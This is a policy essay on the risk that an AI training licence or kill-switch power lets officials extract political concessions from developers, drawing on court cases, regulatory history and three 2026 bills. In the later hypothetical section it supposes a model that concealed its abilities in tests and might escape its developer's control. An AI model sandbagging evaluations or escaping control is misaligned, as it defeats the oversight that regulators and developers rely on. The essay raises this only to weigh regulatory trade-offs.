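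An official could make a demand that might sound reasonable, such as "balance" on a disputed election or fewer answers about a current scandal. Researchers could ask a model the same questions before and after a licence decision, but they would struggle to tell whether the developer changed the answers because of political pressure or for its own reasons.

Officials could use "safety" as a pretext for political pressure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that people disagree sharply about notions of safety that include bias and "misinformation", and it concentrates on loss of control. If a licensing law included bias in its safety test, officials could bargain with firms over how their models answer political questions while appearing to do their job.

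An officeholder might also want privileged access, such as an early copy for a favoured agency or a version without the public safeguards. Governments need some access to test models, so a rule that allowed testing but barred private use would be hard to enforce. Conner's worry about one political party getting better AI than the other would apply to models still in training as well as finished ones.

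The easiest demand to imagine is that a company remove its limits on how its models are used, because the Pentagon has already demanded this of Anthropic, which could withstand the consequences of refusing. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been able to stop Anthropic from training its next model, refusing would have endangered its sales to all customers, and it might have dropped its two remaining restrictions.

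An officeholder could also ask for payment, as Trump did when he sought shares of revenue from Nvidia. The payment could be a percentage of a model's earnings, some of the developer's stock or free computing time. Of all these concessions, money might do the least direct harm to users, because it need not change the product.

The proposals for a training veto are meant to prevent disasters, and none aims to create political leverage over firms. The question is what later officeholders could do with the veto.

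### Whether training and weights count as speech

A developer's chances in court would depend partly on whether the First Amendment protects what it was trying to do. No court has settled this. Protection may differ for the code engineers write, the weights training produces, and the answers users read.

Code has a good claim to protection as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but arms export rules required a licence. A federal appeals court treated the source code as expression because programmers use it to share ideas with each other. It did not extend that reasoning to object code, the form that computers run. The decision is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also protected source code but said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest.

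Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms but not weights. Engineers discuss algorithms, whereas weights are a large set of numbers that instruct a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, draws the same distinction. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a Californian safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It adds that no human writes weights or can read them, and it compares safety rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

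Others think the models themselves deserve strong protection. An opposing article in Lawfare describes them as "pure speech", which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a developer exercises editorial control when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information.

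A mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and the company argued that the chatbot's messages were protected speech. The judge, one of the first to face this question, said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and let the case continue. The case later settled, according to Barthold (2026) in *AI and the First Amendment*. Barthold warns that if AI answers have no protection, the government could dictate what models say about its own conduct. Salib argues that AI answers are not themselves protected speech, but that the First Amendment still gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that help people speak and listen.

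Barthold's argument is more persuasive against a demand that a firm change its model's answers than against a licence based on computing power. A court would probably treat a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a rule about conduct, because it applies whatever answers the model gives, whereas a requirement to speak well of the president plainly regulates content. Even the Lawfare article defending the Californian bill argues that courts should strike down a law that stops AI systems from criticising the government.

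If training is not speech, a developer could not use *Lakewood* to challenge a vague licensing law in advance. It would have to wait until officials refused a license or delayed long enough for it to challenge the delay, and then argue that they had broken the licensing statute or acted irrationally.

A developer could still sue for retaliation even if training a model is not speech, because the claim depends on what the company said. Keen Umbehr's rubbish collection was not speech either, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected his criticism of the county that hired him. The developer would have to prove the motive, though, and officials can easily explain a refusal as caution about an untested model. If a chip key failed to renew, there might be no explanation to challenge.

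Even if training is speech, a veto might survive in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. They think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to justify, because the government would probably have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though the legal status of weights is unclear. That seems sensible, because lawmakers can provide those protections without waiting for the courts.

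The wording of the statute would also matter. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify exactly what a developer is entitled to and when. A developer with a legal right to a licence once it meets the conditions can demand a fair hearing. If officials may refuse for any reason they find sufficient, the developer is closer to asking for a favour.

### Could developers resist?

The government depends on AI developers in a way it does not depend on ABC. It wants their models for defence and research, and it does not want China to take the lead. Stopping an important training run could therefore hurt the officials who ordered it. In the earlier bargaining model, if carrying out a threat would hurt an official as much as the concession would help, the threat makes sense only if the firm is more than 50% likely to give in. If carrying it out would hurt three times as much, the threshold rises to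 75%.

The government needs capable models more than it needs any particular company. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. A developer with a large lead would be hard to replace, but one with several close competitors would have much less power. Officials can also limit the harm to the government by delaying a training run for a few weeks instead of stopping it.

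Moving abroad would be difficult because a large training run needs a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity, and American export rules already reach many foreign data centres. Belfield also proposes an international agreement under which countries without approved AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Withholding a chip key would stop the chip in any country. Over time, controls like these might encourage other countries to build their own chips, as Ball says American export controls have already encouraged China to do. That would weaken the veto, but probably too late to help a company whose run is on hold now.

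Developers could also publish their weights, which would put a finished model beyond anyone's control, as Khawam points out in discussing the limits of export controls. But publishing weights would not help with a model not yet trained, and it would give competitors a valuable product for free. A developer might do better to publish the official's demand. Anthropic's public refusal in February brought it a lot of attention, although Judge Lin found that the company was punished partly for criticizing the government.

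The small number of firms could make abuse easier to notice. If five to ten companies each start one or two large runs a year, journalists and members of Congress would have five to twenty decisions a year to follow. A refusal would be front-page news if the company disclosed it. Ball also thinks that having few frontier developers makes the industry easier for the law to oversee.

A pattern of favoritism would be much harder to prove with training runs, however. Suppose officials approve 90% of applications from friendly developers and 70% from critics. After ten applications from each group, we would expect nine approvals for the friendly developers and seven for the critics. But if officials treated both groups alike and approved 80% of all applications, the friendly group would still get at least two more approvals than the critics about one time in five. The study of tariff exemptions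 compared 7,015 applications, and there will never be that many training runs to compare.

Another objection is that officials do not need a new veto because they can already pressure AI companies in other ways. In 2026 they used export letters and a supply chain label against Anthropic, and McMullan and Frazier describe several more methods. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a training veto would change much. If a president can already force a company to withdraw its best model within ninety minutes, a veto may add only modest danger.

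But the existing methods are poorly suited to stopping training. The export letter concerned access by foreigners, and Anthropic could continue its research while Fable was offline. Officials also had to stretch their legal powers, which gave Anthropic grounds to object. Mark and Scher think that only Congress can create a general approval system for AI, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of such importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly sees only a narrow legal path to federal regulation of models with public weights. A licensing statute would remove much of this legal doubt and give officials a power they now lack. It might reduce their overall leverage only if Congress also limited their other powers.

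Interest groups, as well as officeholders, would want to use the veto. Ball fears that a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" for every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby for conditions that protect their work. A politician might then demand a concession on behalf of supporters, which would look more like ordinary politics than a personal shakedown.

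Ball separately objects to controls inside chips, saying they would put a government-mandated security vulnerability into American computing hardware. He also worries that they could be used to spy on users. Petrie's security blocks seem less open to the spying complaint because they send out random numbers, not the content of the computation. But someone who stole the keys could unlock chips without permission, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups and requiring several parties to act together to use the keys.

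Unregulated AI developers would also hold dangerous power. A chief executive could bias a model's political answers without asking anyone, and American voters could not vote that person out. The executive might also start a dangerous training run because a competitor was about to start one. Government abuse is worse in one respect, since a customer can leave a company more easily than a company can leave its government. But a dangerous model could still harm people who never chose to use it.

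How much abuse of a veto is worth risking depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad training run could cause $10 trillion of damage. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion, nearly fifty times the cost of leaving the cluster idle for a month. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million, about the cost of leaving it idle for a day and a half. People who disagree about a training veto often disagree about this probability, and no one can yet measure it well.

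Someone who thinks the probability is high still has a strong reason to worry about political leverage, because an officeholder who trades approvals for favours may approve a reckless developer that cooperates and hold back a careful one that does not.

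## Licence terms that would reduce the leverage, and their cost

The leverage a training veto gives officials depends on its terms. Congress could limit their grounds for refusal, the time they take to decide and what they may ask for in return for approval. Each limit would also restrict an honest regulator who suspects a danger but cannot yet prove it. American agencies already work under most of these limits, so there is some evidence of their drawbacks.

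### Published tests and equal treatment

An official who must apply a published test has less room to invent a reason for refusing. Broadcasters have had some of this protection since 1996 when they renew their licences. A training licence could list the required test results and security measures, and officials would have to approve any developer that met them.

But somebody has to write the list before the danger appears. When a new aircraft has a feature the ordinary rules do not cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes "special conditions" for it, as it did in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in two weeks, in a fleet that had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA was able to ground the aircraft, for about three months,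 because it also had an emergency power that did not depend on the published conditions.

Companies can also design products to fall just within a published limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Regulators could make this harder by publishing the method and the pass mark but keeping the test questions secret.

Equal treatment means that two developers with the same results get the same licensing decision. Courts already ask for something like this. The FCC refused to renew a Florida radio station's licence because its owners had helped to rig television quiz shows, although it had renewed the licences of NBC, which broadcast some of those shows. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), a federal appeals court sent the case back because the agency had not explained why it treated the two differently.

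A rule that the regulator must restrict comparable models alike, or explain why not, would have been awkward for the Commerce Department in June 2026, because Anthropic found that rival models could reproduce the flaw in Fable. The drawback is that a regulator who overlooks a danger in one company's model may find it harder to stop the next company. Models with equal test scores can also differ in important ways, for instance if one developer guards its weights badly.

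### Deadlines and drug approval

Delay is the easiest way for an agency to punish a company, and the agency loses that option if applications are automatically approved after a deadline. American drug law once had such a deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the drugmaker Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, doubted the safety data and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress abolished automatic approval that year.

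Kelsey used the clock to protect the public, but another official could use the same manoeuvre to hold up a critic's training run.

After drug reviews became very slow, Congress tried a softer deadline in 1992. Companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a target date, now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. Nothing happens automatically if the FDA is late. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

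Faster drug approvals may have reduced safety. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need strong new warnings. The FDA disputed their data, but a later study by Carpenter and others found a similar pattern.

Deemed approval still applies to clinical trials. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending the FDA its plan, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", which it must explain in writing. A training run is more like a trial than a drug sale, because the public is not yet using the product. Mark and Scher, who draw on drug regulation, warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

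With deemed approval for AI licences, an administration could also help a friendly developer by letting the deadline pass, and no official would have to sign anything. An understaffed agency might miss the deadline by accident. Sending the application to a judge after a missed deadline would be safer, because officials would still lose the power to stall and no training run would start unexamined.

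### Proof in court and orders that lapse

Since *Freedman*, film censors have had to go to court to ban a film, and antitrust officials must do so to stop a merger. Congress set different rules for factories and mines. If a safety inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory, the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to stop the work. The judge can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts five days at most. In a mine, the inspector can order everyone out at once and the operator can challenge the order afterwards, which makes sense because gas can explode before a judge has time to rule.

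A training run falls between the two. It lasts weeks or months, so a judge usually has time to rule, but there would be no time if a model were already escaping its developer's control.

One compromise is to let officials act before a hearing but make their order lapse after a fixed period. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it kept the shares of Canadian Javelin off the market for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing an order on the same facts. A ban on such renewals stops officials from turning a short order into a long one, but it may also force them to let a run on a firm continue even though the danger hasn't changed.

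### Reasons, side deals and the Tunney Act

Giving written reasons takes a regulator a few hours and commits it to an official explanation before lawyers can improve it. The Pentagon lost in California partly because its own memorandum listed Anthropic's statements to the press as a risk. Some reasons would have to stay secret, such as a spy's report or instructions for making a weapon, but a judge can read those in private.

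A ban on conditions unrelated to the danger would rule out payments, shares in the company and changes to a model's political answers. But the export law's ban on fees did not stop officials from asking Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue. A better ban would void the unlawful condition and leave the approval standing, so a company that agreed under pressure could later stop paying. Regulators would lose some useful bargains unless the law made exceptions, such as letting them require a limited amount of computing time for government tests.

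Contacts with the White House are harder to police. The Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after the ITT affair, is the nearest working example. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust case in court, it must publish the terms, explain their effect on competition and take public comments for 60 days. The companies must disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement, apart from those between their trial lawyers and the department. A judge then decides whether the deal is in the public interest.

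Judges have approved nearly all of the antitrust settlements they have reviewed under the Tunney Act. One refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, but an appeals court overruled him. Congress tried to make the review stricter in 2004. But the Act does not require officials to disclose what they say to each other, so it would not have exposed Nixon's telephone call about ITT.

The review can also come too late. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, and the companies merged within days. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed the next month, said that politically connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement. The department said it had settled on the merits. A judge let Democratic state attorneys general join the review in November, more than four months after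 the merger.

A log for AI licences should cover the White House's contacts with the regulator as well as the company's, and officials should publish it before they decide on a licence. This would do little harm to safety if they could delay publishing intelligence warnings. But the log would miss a lot, because a president can make a wish known on television, as Trump did with ABC.

### Three proposals from 2026

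Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which *Politico* published on 16 October.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
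|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks it to |
| Test | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | A serious incident, such as a loss of control | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
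| What officials can stop | Development, release and internal use | Models in use | Release and use |
| How fast | As soon as the developer receives the order | On the secretary's order | Once the judge agrees |
| How long | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Sponsors mention no limit | 45 days at first |
| Review | Hearing, then federal court | Sponsors mention none | The judge rules before anything stops |

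The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a training veto, because the secretary could halt a model's development, but it also contains the most safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and must justify the order at an expedited hearing if the developer requests one. Congress receives every order. The bill's text (US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) also requires each order to state what would end it.

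A hostile secretary could still find gaps. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for one, so the department could avoid assessments by publishing no methods. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but does not need that officer's agreement. A final order may be renewed only on a "fresh finding", which does not clearly require fresh facts, so the secretary could keep renewing an order on the same facts, as the SEC once did.

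The AI Kill Switch Act would also make developers keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown, that should match the severity of the incident. But the bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*), which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*), so a developer would almost certainly obey first and sue later. If the order had no expiry date, the developer might have to obey it for a long time.

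Anthropic's draft gives officials the least discretion. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill addresses only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and that the developer may pay its evaluator.

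The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this makes a dangerous model very hard to block, and reads it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from leaving it in use.

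Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody does. He compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that AI accidents may be irreversible, so the model should come down first and the argument should follow. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but thinks a formal power with quick court review would be better than the improvised action against Fable.

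The critics have the better case on emergencies. Congress could let Commerce stop a model for a few days while a judge considers the evidence and makes the final decision. It could also fix the omission Calvin noticed by adding one sentence.

None of this stops officials from favouring a reckless developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to act. State attorneys general have been the main check on favours in merger reviews. The FRONTIER Act would let them sue over violations of its reporting and auditing rules, but would stop states from adding their own rules. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to revise its wording on state laws.

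### A hold after criticism of the president

Suppose a developer has applied for permission to train a model on its new $10 billion cluster. Its chief executive criticises the president on television, and the next morning the regulator puts the application on hold.

Without any of these terms, the regulator can cite unspecified safety concerns and set no date. The company's lawyers expect a court ruling to take six months and put the added risk of a final refusal at 10%. The run is worth $5 billion to the company.

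Under these terms, the regulator has 30 days to decide and 15 more to persuade a judge, using published tests that the company has passed. The lawyers now put the added risk of refusal at 1%. The table again assumes that the company recovers 70% of the idle chips' value by using them for other work.

| | Without the terms | With the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 180 days | 45 days |
| Cost of the delay | $370 million | $92 million |
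| Expected loss from refusal | $500 million | $50 million |
| Legal fees | $10 million | $10 million |
| Largest concession worth making | $880 million | $152 million |

The terms remove more than four-fifths of the leverage. But meeting a demand for $16 million, the sum Paramount paid, would still cost a firm less than resisting it.

The official's position changes more. The regulator would have to sign a false reason, disclose any call from the White House and explain to a judge why a rival with the same test results is already training. In the earlier bargaining model, suppose this raises the official's loss from carrying out the threat from a tenth of the concession's value to all of it. The threat is then worth making only if the company is more than 50% likely to give in, compared with 9% before. An honest regulator who had found a problem before the interview could use the same records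 to show it.

### If the danger is real

Suppose the timing really is a coincidence. An earlier model from the same company behaved oddly in tests, as if it were concealing its abilities. The regulator's scientists think there is a one in ten chance that the new model will escape the company's control, but the company has passed every published test. A judge who requires proof of an imminent catastrophe will let the run go ahead. Without the terms, the regulator could have delayed the run until it had better evidence.

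A strict standard of proof would stop fewer dangerous runs than a looser one, but it would also delay fewer safe ones. Suppose that 100 applications worry the regulator and that ten of them are for dangerous runs. Under a strict standard, the government stops four of those ten and no safe runs. Under a looser one, it stops nine but also holds up 30 safe runs for 45 days each, at a total cost of about $2.8 billion. The looser standard is worth that cost if each of the five extra dangerous runs it stops had more than about a one in 18,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. This calculation leaves out the political harm of making a pretext easier to defend.

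A law can accept weak evidence for a short first order and demand more for each renewal, roughly as the FRONTIER Act does. Officials could still abuse the first 45 days, which would cost the developer $92 million or more. Cutting the first order to ten days would reduce that cost to about $21 million, but scientists could hardly test a suspicious model properly in that time. If they found nothing conclusive before the order lapsed, the run would continue with the danger unresolved.

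### Powers outside the licence

A well-written licence would still leave officials other ways to hurt a developer. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act, but they could use other powers by citing a different reason, as they did for the June export letter and the supply chain label. Anthropic's draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the Commerce Department could send the June letter again.

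The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model, whichever law it uses. These terms would close the most obvious gap, but they might slow an export order aimed at a hostile government.

These terms would not cover purchasing, merger reviews, visas for foreign researchers or the price of chips. A president who could not interfere with a training run could still extend the 25% chip tariff to American data centres and then exempt the developers he preferred. The tariff might add up to $2.5 billion to the cost of a $10 billion cluster.
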